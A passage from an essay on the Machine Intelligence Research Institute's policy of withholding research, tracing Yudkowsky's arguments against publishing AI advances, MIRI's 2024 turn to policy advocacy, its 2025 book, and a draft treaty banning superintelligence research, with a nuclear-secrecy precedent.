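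A commenter on the chat proposed a sensible compromise in which donors could pay people to work on dangerous ideas if their public work was good enough, without giving special weight to opinions those people couldn't explain. Taylor did not object to such funding. On this view, MIRI was entitled to keep its insights private, but others could reasonably ignore any forecast that depended on them.

### Closing early

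Yudkowsky still thought that AI researchers published far too much. In September 2021 he made this case to invited guests in an online chat that MIRI later published. He said that the time left before AGI was a common resource, and that researchers were using it up to win status and higher salaries. In his view, announcing a result used up some of that time, and releasing the method, then the code, then the trained model used up more at each step. He wanted DeepMind and other companies to let people earn promotions for unpublished discoveries.

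He also wanted companies to do this early. If a company waits until its system is obviously close to AGI, he argued, almost everything that others need will already be public, and they may be only three months behind. This is an objection to the plan of OpenAI's founders, who meant to start open and become closed later. He added that keeping a secret within a company isn't enough if 150 employees know it, since some of them will chat with outsiders over a beer.

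If Yudkowsky was right, MIRI's nondisclosure could save very little of the common resource, because much larger companies were using most of it. In his exchange with Taylor, Soares said that various companies had become better at keeping their newest results private, at least until somebody else reproduced them, but still had a long way to go.

In 2000, Yudkowsky wanted open code so that a nervous board could not take the project away from its engineers. He still distrusted the board in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, but there he worried that it might release the code. He wrote that one mark of a well-run project was a board that would not object if the technical leaders stood ready to erase the disks in case the board tried to open-source the AI.

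He and Soares did want companies to be open about their intentions. In 2022, OpenAI published its plan for aligning AI. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the plan, but *A challenge for AGI organizations*, which Rob Bensinger wrote up for them, praised OpenAI for publishing it and urged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs. This fits the Institute's old practice of publishing its goals while withholding some of its technical work.

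### Arguing in public

In the 2021 discussion of Taylor's post, someone defended MIRI against the charge of being an advocacy group by pointing out that it "basically hasn't said anything for the last 4 years". But in January 2024, in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI ranked policy as its first priority, public communication second and research third. It now hoped that governments would agree to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than humans, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

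One reader of the update welcomed the change, reasoning that if people couldn't speed up alignment research, they had to slow down AI. The reader also wondered whether staff whom MIRI had probably hired for technical ability could do such different work. MIRI hired new people for much of it, including writers and a technical governance team that studies how governments could limit AI and check that others are doing the same.

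In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. It argues that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, which is essentially the argument the Institute had always been willing to publish. MIRI was still promoting the book a year later, when Sabien announced that MIRI was giving away 1,000 electronic copies. Because a warning is useful only if people hear it, the nondisclosure policy has little bearing on this kind of work.

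Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares appears to have said withholding research was a mistake. They came to regard their alignment research as a failure, but they could believe that and still think publishing it would have been worse. They still seem to consider publication dangerous, since their book says the law should stop people from publishing research that makes AI more powerful or more efficient.

### From a private rule to a law

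In November 2025, MIRI's governance team set out a more detailed scheme in a draft international agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing used to train AI systems and track the specialised chips used for it. The agreement would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to check. The limits and the research ban depend on each other, because if someone finds a method that needs a tenth of the computing for the same result, a training run at the legal limit becomes ten times as effective.

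Such a law would go further than a ban on publication, because someone who made a forbidden discovery would break the law even if they followed MIRI's 2018 policy and told nobody.

It would also make independent rediscovery less likely, which private secrecy can't do. In the earlier example with ten groups searching independently, somebody finds the idea after five years on average. If one group keeps its work secret, the other nine take about five and a half years to find it. A law that stopped eight of the ten would raise the average to 25 years. These figures are invented, and a ban that drove the research into secret laboratories would achieve much less.

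The law would restrict people who had never agreed to it. MIRI's researchers chose to work there, and anyone who disliked the policy could leave and publish their own ideas, but researchers could not opt out of a treaty this way. But legislators would have to debate the law in public and courts could review it, whereas nobody outside MIRI had any say in what it withheld.

A legal ban also needs a clearer definition of dangerous research than MIRI ever had. Soares could treat an idea as potentially dangerous until somebody showed that it was harmless, because the only penalty was that a paper went unpublished. A court can't fairly punish a mathematician just because nobody has shown that an idea is harmless. If Yudkowsky was right that much of alignment research is also AGI research, legislators would have to decide which parts of MIRI's former programme to forbid.

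The nearest precedent is American nuclear law, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used this law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works that the writer had put together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published a letter containing much the same information.
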